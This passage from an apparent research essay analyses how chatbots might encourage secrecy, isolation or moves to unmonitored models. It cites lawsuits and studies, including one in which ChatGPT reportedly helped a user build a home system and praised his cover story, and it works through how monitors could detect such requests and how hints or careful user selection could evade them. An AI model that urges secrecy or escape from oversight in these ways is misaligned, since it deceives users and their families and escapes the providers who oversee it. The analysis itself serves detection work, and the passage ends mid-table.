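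OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company's court filing, the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Both sides could be right about what the chats contain, since the complaint also mentions crisis resources and "gentle suggestions to reach out for help".

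The figure of 100 shows little about secrecy, though, because as Tuquero describes the filing, it covers both crisis resources and trusted individuals. A hotline number doesn't replace a mother whom the chatbot has just advised him not to tell. A hundred referrals on other days also wouldn't make up for a reply that kept him from alerting his family on the day he proposed doing so.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, it said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and it would follow the court's decision about the rest. With the full transcripts, an outsider could count how often ChatGPT steered Adam towards the people he knew and how often it steered him away from them.

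None of this hid anything from OpenAI. The complaint says that the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. It also says that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if nobody had searched Adam's devices after his death. OpenAI therefore had far more information than his parents did. The parental controls that can send parents a warning arrived in September 2025, five months after he died.

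### Shamblin v. OpenAI

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas student, took his own life in July 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), his family filed a suit in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025 that blames ChatGPT for his mental illness and death.

Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family* that, according to the suit, Shamblin had already stopped answering his parents' calls because he was anxious about finding a job. ChatGPT allegedly told him this was right and recommended silencing his phone. When he felt guilty about not calling his mother on her birthday, it wrote that he didn't owe anyone his presence "just because a calendar said 'birthday'".

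This is isolation rather than secrecy, since ChatGPT didn't need to ask him to keep anything from his parents if he wasn't talking to them. But isolation is easier to notice than a well-kept secret. His parents saw that he hadn't left home for days and that his phone was dead, so they asked for a wellness check, a visit to see whether someone is safe. Afterwards ChatGPT allegedly called the check "violating" and encouraged him not to reply to his parents.

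Here the second detector raised an alarm, and the chatbot then undermined it. A cultivating chatbot that wanted to avoid such an alarm would do better to have its user keep calling his mother and tell her that everything was fine, so a cover story is more worrying than silence, even though silence looks worse. ChatGPT's alleged advice drew attention to Shamblin, which is some evidence against a plan to stay unnoticed. Sycophancy explains much of the advice, since he had already stopped answering the calls when the chatbot approved.

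Neither suit has established what happened. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. The San Francisco Superior Court's order (2026), which followed a hearing on 30 January, covers both Raine and Shamblin. There were about two dozen suits by the latest reported hearing, on 24 July 2026. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the judge was only beginning to plan the proceedings, which could last for years.

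### Seventeen people with AI partners

Lawsuits select for the worst outcomes. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a view of secrecy in relationships that haven't ended in court. It is based on interviews with 17 adults, recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese app RedNote, who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

Several users described chatbots that influenced their decisions about what to disclose, though not always toward disclosing more. One woman hesitated to send ChatGPT a photo of herself because she was worried about privacy. She sent it after ChatGPT told her not to worry and said it wouldn't store the picture. A chatbot can't make that promise, since the company behind it decides what to keep. A man who used Character.AI stopped sending pictures of his face because the chatbot objected.

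The clearest case of secrecy involves a married woman who first asked ChatGPT for workout advice, then began talking to it about her unhappy marriage. She eventually held a wedding ceremony with the chatbot and had rings made that it had picked. She later posted some of their intimate moments online, felt guilty, and told the chatbot. It replied that general updates about their relationship were fine to post but that some things were "meant just for him and I", and it asked her to list what she had posted so they could decide what to delete. She had already deleted all the posts by then, and she said the chatbot was proud of her.

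The chatbot uses the language of exclusive intimacy, but much of its privacy advice is sensible, because people do regret posting intimate conversations. The request to go through her posts is more troubling, since it lets the chatbot influence what others learn about the relationship. But the chatbot left her free to share general news. She was also hiding the ring from her husband when he was at home, but she said this was because he would ask questions and wouldn't understand the expense. Nothing in her account suggests that the chatbot told her to hide it.

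Users often seem to choose secrecy themselves. Eleven of the 17 users worried that their conversations might become known, especially to friends, family or colleagues. People can hide an AI partner for the same reason they hide any relationship they expect others to mock. A user's secrecy is therefore a weak sign of cultivation, and a company that flagged it would mostly find users who were embarrassed. It would learn more by checking whether the user or the AI first suggested secrecy. At least one user didn't hide the relationship. His girlfriend knew about his AI girlfriend and objected when he spent Valentine's Day with the AI, and the couple agreed on rules.

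Recruitment for the study may have missed the people most relevant here. Some candidates asked their AI partners whether to take part, and in several cases this led them to decline. Two of the 17 participants said they joined because their AI partner encouraged them. Ma and colleagues do not report what the chatbots said to those who declined, and a chatbot might have raised an ordinary concern about privacy. But an interviewer is an outsider, so the sample would be missing anyone whose chatbot had talked them out of speaking to outsiders. The study shows that chatbots can influence who hears about a relationship, but not how often they do.

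### Fifty bots and five invented children

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) studied what chatbots say to children by having adults pose as children. The advocacy group worked with another, Heat Initiative, to open Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. The researchers picked 10 popular characters for each child and talked to each character for 15 minutes. They then had longer conversations with the 26 characters that contributed their own ideas and questions. They logged 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours.

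Some characters proposed secrecy unprompted or nearly so. A "teacher" swore a 12-year-old to secrecy before confiding in her. When a 14-year-old worried that their parents wouldn't approve of the relationship, a "boyfriend" character suggested keeping it secret and said the parents "won't suspect a thing". A Star Wars character suggested that a 13-year-old stop taking her prescribed antidepressant, then coached her on hiding this from her parents. This last example fails both tests badly because it involves a kind of cover story, doesn't serve the child's interests, and keeps the advice from the people who could correct it.

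In other conversations, the invented child proposed the deception. One boy suggested that his homework helper pretend to be a school friend when it texted him at dinner, and it agreed. A sycophantic model would be expected to agree. The group's list of harms puts suggesting, supporting and encouraging secrets under one heading, and the published totals don't count secrecy separately. The test is therefore good evidence that companion characters would help children deceive their parents, but it doesn't show how often the characters proposed it.

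Other reasons for caution are that the groups campaign for tighter rules on such products, the researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, and they continued only with the more talkative characters. Tuquero notes that Character.AI has also changed since the research, having stopped letting minors chat directly with its characters in November 2025.

One episode makes role-play a likely explanation for much of this. After Character.AI's filter blocked one of its messages, a character pressed a 12-year-old to move to a "private chat" and explained how to do it in the browser. ParentsTogether Action compares this to the way predators move children to less supervised apps, but notes that the chat was already private. The character insisted that the new one would be exactly the same, only private. Such a move would not help a system escape a filter, but a system imitating how people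 behave in this kind of story would make the request whether or not it worked.

### Secrecy as a stage of grooming

Models of child grooming usually describe stages that include gaining access to a child, building trust, isolating the child from protective adults and keeping the child silent. Secrecy and isolation matter so much because the people around the child are often the only ones who might detect the grooming. A chatbot that copies this behaviour gains less from it, because its provider has a log of the conversation even if the child tells no one.

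The stages of grooming describe known abuse better than they predict new abuse. Researchers build such models largely from cases of actual abuse, which can show how often groomers ask for secrecy. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often harmless adults ask for it, as grandparents do when they tell children to keep quiet about presents. Offenders don't have to follow the stages in order, so a request for secrecy may come too late to help prevent abuse.

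Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 relationships between a child and an adult outside the household involves grooming, and that 80% of groomers ask for secrecy. If 1% of harmless adults also ask for it, about 7% of the adults who ask are groomers, and if 5% do, under 2% are. A narrower sign, such as asking a child to hide the relationship itself from their parents, would distinguish groomers more reliably. If 40% of groomers ask for that, but only 0.1% of harmless adults do, about 29% of those who ask are groomers.

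Even 7% can justify a mild response. A parent who hears that a coach has asked for secrecy can ask the child about it without accusing anyone. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, although nobody knows how often harmless ones ask for secrecy. When a model advises a user to keep something from his family, the company could have a separate system add a suggestion to talk it over with one person he trusts. The suggestion wouldn't harm someone organising a surprise party, and a victim of abuse should hear it anyway. Martin might then show his brother the message about the server.

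## Moving the user to another channel or a locally run model

So far every message has stayed in the company's log. Moving to another channel would let the relationship continue where the company cannot see it. The chatbot might tell Martin that another company's service would suit the two of them better, or that he could run an AI on his own computer and never lose their conversations again.

After a user moves, the provider still has the earlier conversations, including the chatbot's suggestion to leave, for as long as its retention rules allow. It can't see later conversations, so it would miss the request for a favour if the chatbot waits until after the move to ask.

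### Who can see what after a move

How much the provider loses depends on where Martin goes.

| Destination | Who can read the new conversation | What reaches the original provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another company's chatbot | The new company | Nothing |
| An outside app that rents the original model | The app's developer and the provider | The text, usually without the user's name |
| A service that keeps no chats, or encrypts saved ones | The service's software while it answers, and afterwards nobody or only the user | Nothing, unless the service uses its model |
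| A messaging app connected to an AI agent | Whoever runs the agent, and the company whose model it uses | The text, if the agent uses its model |
| A local model (an open-weight model on the user's own hardware) | The user and anyone else with access to the computer | Nothing |

Outside apps reach a model through an API, a channel that lets one company's software send text to another's. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms let it keep this text for up to 30 days to look for abuse, with exemptions for approved customers. Anthropic may have ended such exemptions for its strongest models. Even a provider that keeps the text may not know that it is Martin's, because it sees one business account carrying thousands of people's messages. A running total of evidence about him would therefore restart at zero when he moved to the app.

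Zero retention and encryption restrict what people can read later more than what software can check at the time. A model has to read a message to answer it, so a classifier can score the message at that moment. Apps normally send the earlier conversation with each new message, so the classifier could judge the whole conversation too. The same is true when Martin reaches an agent through an encrypted messaging app. Encryption stops the messaging company from reading the messages, but the agent receives them as readable text and passes them to whichever model writes the replies.

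A closed model, whose weights the company keeps private, can keep talking to Martin only where its provider or a cloud company licensed by the provider runs it. If he moves somewhere neither company can see, a different model will answer him. This limit doesn't apply if the original chatbot was open-weight, because he can download the same model, provided his computer can run it.

### What a user can carry away

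Martin can take a persona file from a closed model. This is a prompt, chat history or memory text that another model can use to imitate the character. The new model reads the file and predicts how that character would continue.

The file can sometimes be very short. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collected 4,536 fables from 12 models, using three versions of the system prompt (the instructions given to a model before the conversation). One was empty, and another was the leaked original prompt for Sydney, the character behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. The third stated only that the model was Sydney, which can work only if the model has already learned about Sydney from its training text. Nobody has written about Martin's chatbot, so its file would have to contain all the information about it.

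A persona prompt changes a language model's internal workings as well as its tone. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compares models under a liberal and a conservative persona. The researchers pushed a model's internal state along the direction for one concept and measured how far other concepts moved with it. Each persona's own internal layout predicted these side effects best, with correlations of 0.59 for the liberal and 0.74 for the conservative, but the opposite persona's layout still predicted them moderately well, at 0.44 and 0.57. This suggests that the prompt partly reorganises the model, but much stays the same whichever persona it adopts.

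Memory limits the size of the model a user can run at home. The size of a model's weights in bytes is roughly its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. The open-weight model Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each it needs 35 GB, and the best gaming cards of 2025 had 32 GB. The conversation needs memory too, because the model stores internal results for every token it has read. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives dimensions for this model that work out to about 0.33 MB per token at 2 bytes a number. If Martin and the chatbot each wrote 20 messages a day for six weeks, at 100 tokens a message, the full history would run to 168,000 tokens and need 55 GB, more than the model's weights. He would probably bring a summary instead.

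### Whether the original aim would survive

Suppose the chatbot wants the server for its own purposes, and Martin pastes a summary of their six weeks of conversation into another company's model. Would the new model ask him for the server?

Philosophers disagree about whether the AI would be the same individual after the conversation moved to a different model. David Chalmers holds that the individual continues as long as each model takes over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin think the transcript preserves too little for that. When Llama 3 70B reads the 101st token of a text, it draws on 64,000 separate streams of information, each made up of 128 numbers, from the first 100 tokens. The transcript preserves none of these streams, and a new model would compute its own from the same words. On the view they defend at this point, the individual is one model running one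 conversation, so a different model would be a different individual.

The threat model doesn't depend on whether a successor is the same individual, because it could ask for the server either way. There is some evidence that text can pass on an aim. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six AI agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a system prompt with an ideology and an urge to spread it. That agent could only send direct messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if it ended up advocating the ideology in its own memory file, the notes it would rely on after losing its context.

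A belief in the supremacy of AI over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideologies, such as devotion to whales, generally spread more easily. The result for Qwen matters most here because it is an open-weight model whose weights need only about 16 GB at 4 bits. The test favoured the ideologies, though, because another model had rewritten the infectious prompts over many generations to make them spread. A brief warning in an agent's own system prompt stopped them almost completely.

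Those agents also spread their aims openly, whereas Martin's chatbot has been hiding its aim. If the summary states the aim, Martin can read it, and so can the old provider if the chatbot wrote the summary in a logged conversation. If the summary leaves the aim out, the new model gets the chatbot's warm personality and its memory of Martin's divorce, but not its interest in servers. A fresh copy of the old model might arrive at the same aim again because it has the same weights, but another company's model may have quite different inclinations.

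Martin himself is a better means of passing the project on to a successor. If he already believes the project matters, he will bring it up, and a sycophantic successor will help him with it whether or not it has any aims of its own. This works only if Martin knows the project's real purpose, or if he believes in a false purpose that happens to serve the real one.

A chatbot with an aim would have to weigh these losses against its chance of being caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model has a 40% chance of pursuing the aim and, if it does, is half as likely as the old one to get the favour. Moving would then cut the chance of getting the favour to 20% of what it would be if the chatbot stayed and wasn't caught. Staying is better unless the company has more than an 80% chance of catching the chatbot first. A cultivating chatbot would do better to stay and ask for the favour,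 given the monitoring that companies describe publicly.

### How much weaker the model at home would be

The figure of one half may be too pessimistic or too generous, depending on the favour. Beckmann and Butlin describe frontier systems as at least 20 times the size of Llama 3 70B. That implies at least 1.4 trillion parameters, which at 4 bits each would fill 22 of those 32 GB gaming cards, more than people run at home.

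Smaller models catch up quickly, however. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best model that could run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged the frontier by about three months on average. Both estimates are a year old and rely on benchmarks, which can make small models look better than they are in everyday use.

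The lag probably matters more for technical work than for friendship. In the romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues, a model released in February 2025 got more volunteers to install an app than the human partners did. If Epoch's estimate also applied to building rapport, which nobody has tested, a comparable model would have fitted on a gaming graphics card by early 2026. A locally run model could then keep a user attached even if it were much worse than the model it replaced at the work the project required.

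### Lopez's study of Spiral Personas

The main evidence that chatbots suggest such moves comes from *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025). Lopez wanted to know what the AIs were doing in cases people called AI psychosis. She went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites by hand, in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work.

Lopez found a recurring type of character, which she named the Spiral Persona after the symbol it used most. In a typical case, a ChatGPT user reported in April 2025 that their AI had "awakened". In May the pair introduced themselves on Reddit with a long manifesto, and by June they had a project, such as campaigning for AI rights or founding a forum. By July the AI was often writing nearly everything the account posted. Almost all the cases began with ChatGPT, probably with the model GPT-4o. Lopez suspects that a 27 March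 update to the model caused them, while users credited the memory feature that arrived on 10 April.

According to Lopez, users fairly often transferred these personas to other companies' models, and it often seemed to be the AI's idea. They did this with persona files for one particular character, which the community calls spores. Users shared guides that a non-technical person could follow to make them. A seed is a prompt of a paragraph or two meant to bring out a persona of the same general type. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

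One user described a transfer in the comments under the post. He fed transcripts from model to model, then had the AI condense itself into a short text. He reports that Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi all produced the same persona from that text, but that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gradually returned to their normal behavior. This is weak evidence of how faithful the copies were, because he was recalling a period in which he says he was delusional.

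Some exchanges looked like attempts to keep humans from reading them. In one, two personas switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that anyone can decode in seconds. Lopez decoded the messages and found commitments to non-violence and the preservation of life. The spelling was worse than in the messages before the switch, which suggests that the models did the encoding themselves.

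Other messages consisted of emoji and symbols. Lopez gave one to several models without context, and some of their translations shared themes, such as minds that should not be confined. Kimi K2 translated it as advice about taking notes, while Claude Sonnet 4's response was that it had no meaning. Lopez concluded that the symbols convey meaning, but poorly. They are more useful to a human investigator, since she found that alchemical triangles are a good sign of a Spiral Persona. That doesn't make them a sign of cultivation, and a chatbot trying to go unnoticed would have good reason to leave them out.

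Lopez has recorded 115 cases on Reddit, some of which involved no delusion, and guesses with little confidence that there are 2,000 to 10,000 in total. Her sample consists of people who post about their AI, so it leaves out anyone whose chatbot asked them to keep quiet. It may also overrepresent moves, because a persona copied to a second model is more likely to still exist when a researcher looks. She doesn't report how often the AI suggested the move. She also found few transcripts, and without one it is hard to tell whether the chatbot raised the idea or the user hinted at it first. Commenters asked her for raw data and user interviews, and she agreed that more rigorous work was needed.

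The study is reasonable evidence that chatbots sometimes suggest moving, but weak evidence about how often or why. It doesn't point to an attempt to avoid monitors in particular, since these personas published their manifestos under their users' accounts and seem to have sought another model mostly to continue after a chat ended.

### Persona, model or meme

Lopez thinks the persona is the agent and the model is only what it runs on, largely because the same character can continue in a different model. If so, a move off the platform would be a fairly literal escape for the persona.

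A pseudonymous reply, *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), objects that, by her own data, the model plays a larger part. GPT-4o started the vast majority of cases, while other models could keep a persona going but rarely produced one unprompted. The phenomenon also declined noticeably in August 2025, after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. If the personas could run equally well on any model, losing one should have mattered less.

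Raymond Douglas (2026) argues in *Persona Parasitology* that what reproduces is a meme, a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, rather than the persona or the model. On his account, the persona is more like a symptom. If so, a persona could be sincere about wanting peaceful coexistence while belonging to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. It could also suggest a move to another provider without planning to evade anyone, because only patterns that include the suggestion survive a model's retirement.

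Douglas makes predictions that others can check. By late 2026, distinct strains of persona should exist, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid public spread. Strains that depend on one user's continued devotion should do that user less harm, since a user who ends up in hospital can't sustain them. By that reasoning, a persona on a home computer should do its user fairly little harm. If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months and spread through channels that nobody monitors.

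Only the last prediction bears on evasion. Selection could produce behaviour that looks like that of a model aware of monitoring, but it needs many rounds of fairly accurate copying, and Douglas concedes that there may have been too few. He compares the patterns to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way and that can also arise spontaneously. If a seed only triggers something the model was already prone to, very little passes from one model to the next, and improvements would not easily accumulate.

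Consistent with this, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the prompts that spread best in their experiments kept drifting towards consciousness, science fiction and words like "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes", largely regardless of the ideology. They suggest that models associate such language with the spread of ideas. Spiral Personas use much the same vocabulary, so two that look like copies may have arisen separately. One could test this by writing persona files for two clearly different characters, giving them to several new models, and asking judges to match each resulting persona to its character without knowing which file produced it. If the judges could only tell that both were mystical, the files would be preserving little that is specific to each character.

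### James and "Eu"

A commenter pointed out to Lopez that none of the AIs in her study was telling its user to set up a server with an open-weight model. Lopez said she hadn't seen that either, but that it wouldn't surprise her. A very similar case had occurred that summer in upstate New York.

*They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* (Gold, 2025), a CNN report, describes James, a technology worker identified by his middle name, who had used ChatGPT since its release. In May 2025 he began discussing the nature of AI with it. He called it "Eu", from *eunoia*, which it had given as its favourite word. James had been giving it files of their old chats, in effect a persona file, because he thought it needed them to continue where they had left off. Then it drew on an earlier conversation without the files. James didn't know that OpenAI had expanded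 ChatGPT's memory, and he took this as a sign that Eu was sentient. He recalls thinking, "I need to get you out of here."

He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement, or $900 according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). ChatGPT told him what to buy and where, and supplied the commands he pasted into the computer. He told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. That story was his own idea, but ChatGPT praised it as "disarming" and said it "buys us time".

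James also wanted to hide the project from OpenAI, which he feared would shut Eu down. He planned this in conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, so every step was stored on the company's servers. There is no report that anyone at OpenAI noticed. His wife might have noticed, but she had an explanation for the new computer.

The episode lasted nine weeks. It ended when James read a *New York Times* article about Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who had been convinced by ChatGPT that he had invented a new kind of mathematics. About halfway through the article, James recognised himself. By then, the system in his basement was "very slightly cool", in his words, but nothing like the companion he had imagined.

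Sycophancy and role-play can explain this case without assuming that the model was trying to escape its monitors, though it has the outward signs of an escape attempt: a move to hardware that the provider can't see, money, a cover story and talk of buying time. James says he got the idea of freeing Eu when he mistook a product feature for a mind, and the chatbot went along with him, as sycophancy would predict. He now thinks that an earlier conversation about sentient AI had started a role-play without his realising it. The plan also made no sense as an escape. OpenAI had not released GPT-4o's weights, so James could not have run it on any hardware he bought. At best he would have had a much smaller model imitating Eu. A model trying to escape might not have known this, or might have cared only that the character continued, but what happened can be explained without assuming either.

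The case does show that a chatbot can talk a determined user through building a home system, and that doing so takes less technical skill than it appears to. James worked in technology, which will have helped, but he was copying and pasting, and someone like Martin could do that too.

Brooks's story suggests that a cultivating chatbot would take a risk by moving a user to another provider. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his discoveries were real, and it kept assuring him that they were. Then he took them to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him that they weren't possible, and the delusion began to collapse. A second model that has not read the persona file may give the user an independent opinion.

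### How fraudsters and recruiters do it

People who cultivate others online often move them to private channels. The US Federal Trade Commission received nearly 70,000 reports of romance scams in 2022, with losses of $1.3 billion. Of those who lost money, 40% said the contact began on social media, and many described moving quickly to WhatsApp, Google Chat or Telegram.

Spies use professional networking sites in a similar way. Britain's security service MI5 said in 2021 that people using fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 UK nationals over five years. In 2023 its head said Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The recruiter usually starts by offering consulting work, then moves the conversation to email or a messaging app before asking for anything sensitive.

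A fraudster who moves his victim from a dating site to WhatsApp loses almost nothing. He can continue the same plan, and the site can no longer interrupt the conversation by closing his account. A chatbot that moves its user out of the provider's sight can't follow if its weights are closed, so it has to rely on a different model to continue. This is a good reason not to assume that a capable model would copy the fraudster's habit, although one imitating human manipulators might do so without reasoning through the consequences.

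Platforms can respond before the move, while they can still see the conversation. Since 2022 LinkedIn has warned users about some messages that ask them to continue elsewhere, and let them report the message without the sender knowing. HRGuard also gives points for a private channel. A warning suits this sign better than a ban, because honest people also suggest switching apps. Suppose 1% of matches on a dating site are fraudsters, and 90% of them propose another app within a week, as do 30% of everyone else. Then someone who proposes another app within a week has only about a 3% chance of being a fraudster.

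A suggestion to move to another channel may be a stronger sign when it comes from a chatbot than from a dating partner. Dating partners have many reasons to exchange phone numbers, but a company has no commercial reason to train its chatbot to send customers away. That rules out the drive for engagement, which can explain much of the clinging when users try to say goodbye. Sycophancy is also a poor explanation if the user has shown no wish to leave. Role-play is still a possible explanation, since captive AIs in stories usually want to escape.

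### Ordinary reasons to leave

Users have good reasons of their own to move. Someone who discusses his health or his divorce may not want a company to keep the conversation for years. A heavy user may want to stop paying for a subscription, although James's computer cost as much as almost four years of a $20 monthly plan. Companies also retire models that people are fond of. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, Lopez saw users grieve as if for a friend or a lover, and their campaign brought it back within days.

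OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. NPR reported that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% is very roughly 800,000 people. Nobody has counted how many of them tried to rebuild their chatbot's character elsewhere. If 1 in 20 did, that is 40,000 people. If 1 in 1,000 of all ChatGPT users also try a local model in a given year for privacy or to save money, that adds 800,000.

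The top of Lopez's range is 10,000 Spiral Personas. Even if every one of them had talked its user into moving, which is a far too generous assumption, those users would make up only about 1.2% of the people who moved. Nothing in her study shows that any of the personas was cultivating a user for a hidden purpose. Treating everyone who exports a chat history or asks about local models as a suspect would therefore be useless as well as unpleasant.

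As with secrecy, it would be more informative to look at who raised the subject and when. If Martin asks how to keep his job applications private, a chatbot gives him good advice by telling him about local models, even at its own company's expense. But if he is talking about his brother and the chatbot says they could speak more freely on his own machine, the suggestion doesn't respond to anything he asked.

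## Which tactics leave detectable traces

Harmless-looking messages and deniable framing leave the whole relationship in the company's log and rely on nobody understanding it. Requests for secrecy and moves to another channel can do more, because they keep future events from the family or the company altogether. But they may also be easier to catch, if three things are true:

1. To keep future contact hidden, the chatbot has to ask the user explicitly to stay silent or go elsewhere.
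2. It has to ask while the company can still see the conversation.
3. Chatbots rarely make such requests in ordinary use.

In that case the request is a strong sign of cultivation, so trying to evade monitoring this way would help reveal it. A cultivating chatbot would then have no safe option, because the log would contain either its request that Martin move the conversation elsewhere or, if it didn't ask, the favour. It would have to bet that one of them would look ordinary.

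### When the chatbot doesn't have to ask

Users sometimes do the hiding themselves. James came up with both the idea of freeing Eu and the story he told his wife. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some of these users designed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the result into several conversations. A chatbot trying to get such a user to move would only have to agree, and its agreement would be hard to tell apart from ordinary sycophancy.

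A chatbot with millions of users could avoid asking for secrecy by cultivating only users who already hide their chats from their families. If 1 user in 20 does this, the chatbot would give up 95% of its candidates. The copies talking to different users wouldn't have to coordinate, because each could stop cultivating any user who tells his family everything. A human recruiter with a few dozen contacts could not be so selective. This is a serious gap in the argument that requests for secrecy would give the chatbot away, although it would still have to find out who hides his chats and ask those users for the favour it is cultivating them for.

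An AI could also hint instead of asking explicitly. "I like that these evenings are just ours" might keep Martin quiet, and it would be much weaker evidence for a monitor because companion characters often write such lines. If explicit requests were 200 times as common in cultivated accounts as in others, and hints only 10 times as common, two or three independent hints would provide as much evidence as one request. Hints are less useful for a move. Martin might take a hint about his brother, but he is unlikely to install a model on his computer because of one. ChatGPT was explicit with James, giving him a shopping list and the commands to paste in.

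### Whether the alarm comes in time

The request enters the log before the user acts on it, but the company may not look at it until later. Martin could open an account with another company within minutes, so only an immediate check could catch him before he left. Building a home system takes longer. James had to buy hardware, and his episode lasted nine weeks, so even a company that checked weekly would have had several chances to find his plans. A request for secrecy leaves the company the most time, because it keeps logging the conversation afterwards.

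An alarm that comes too late for Martin can still help other people. The chatbot that asked him to leave is still talking to them, and the company can test it on similar conversations. The company can also email Martin, though by then he may trust the chatbot more.

The company also has to check what its model writes, and a post on OpenAI's alignment blog shows that OpenAI does this in at least some conversations. An automated reviewer looked for breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. It flagged one conversation in which a user wanted help rewording a message that asked another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant had earlier advised against asking for money, but it wrote the message anyway.

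However, the reviewer flagged the conversation because the message to the other person mentioned distress, a sign that the user might be in trouble, rather than because of the scam. OpenAI calls it "a fortunate catch". The system was meant to judge the model's conduct, but it found this case through the user's words. Martin is content and gives no such signal, so a monitor would have to react to the chatbot's request itself.

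### From a strong sign to a probability

The strength of a request for secrecy as evidence of cultivation depends on how often ordinary chatbots make one, which nobody has measured. If, for example, the chatbot asked for secrecy in 20% of cultivated accounts and 0.1% of all others, the request would be 200 times as likely in a cultivated account, making it a far stronger sign than warmth or flattery could be. But if 1 in 100,000 accounts were cultivated, the request would raise the probability of cultivation to only about 0.2%. A second sign of equal strength, such as an unprompted suggestion to move the conversation elsewhere, would raise it to about 29% if the two signs were independent.

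The table shows the same calculation for a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, counting each user as one account.

| Accounts that show | Cultivated | Not cultivated | Chance that such an account is cultivated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anything at all | 12,000 | About 1.2 billion | 0.001% |
| A request for secrecy | 2,400 | About 1.2 million | 0.2% |
| Both signs, if they are independent | 480 | About 1,200 | 29% |
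| Both signs, if 5% of ordinary accounts with a secrecy request also show the other sign | 480 | About 60,000 | 0.8% |

The 29% depends heavily on the two signs being independent among ordinary accounts. A chatbot that helps an abused woman plan her escape may well advise her to tell her partner nothing and to use an app he doesn't check. A captive AI character in a story may ask for secrecy and a way out. If such cases mean that 5% of the ordinary accounts with a secrecy request also contain a suggestion to move, the second sign has a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 200, and the probability stays below 1%.

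Requiring both signs also misses most cultivated accounts, since only 480 of the 12,000 (4%) show both. The company could catch more by accepting any two signs from a longer list, but each added sign would give ordinary accounts another way to be flagged.

Defining the sign more narrowly may help more than adding signs to the list. A monitor could count a secrecy request only if the chatbot raised the subject, the user had mentioned no danger, and the secret was something the chatbot had asked the user to do. This would exclude most requests about surprise parties and escape plans but still include the one about Martin's server. If it cut the ordinary rate from 0.1% to 0.001% and the rate in cultivated accounts from 20% to 10%, the likelihood ratio would be 10,000, and a single request would raise the probability of cultivation to about 9%. It is unclear whether a monitor could apply this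 definition reliably, because each condition requires it to understand the conversation.

### 120,000 false alarms a week

Even a very accurate detector would also raise many false alarms at this scale. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of 1.2 billion users each week, it would raise 120,000 false alarms a week. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 20,000 hours a week, the work of 500 full-time reviewers. If the detector found half of the 12,000 cultivated accounts over a year, the reviewers would see about 115 real cases a week, or roughly one in every thousand alarms.

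A second automated check that dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 80% of the real cases would leave the reviewers with about 1,200 false alarms and 92 real cases a week, so about 7% of what they read would be real. The second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both are language models that misread spy stories as instructions, they would flag the same innocent people.

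Given these figures, it would be unreasonable to ban a user or call his family because of one request for secrecy. The request is still useful evidence, because a probability of 0.2% is 200 times the base rate. That easily justifies having software read the rest of the account, and it could also justify suggesting that he talk to someone he trusts.

### The logs of 19 users

The rates in these examples are invented, and real logs would be the obvious source of better ones. Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. Where they could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. Some participants came from a support group for people who had suffered emotional harm from AI. After reading samples of the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or a chatbot might do in a message. Gemini 3 Flash then read every message, along with the three before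 it, and scored how well each code fitted.

The table gives some results for the chatbots' messages, averaged over participants. Kappa measures how closely the software agreed with the majority of three human raters, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the chatbot's message does | Share of its messages | Kappa |
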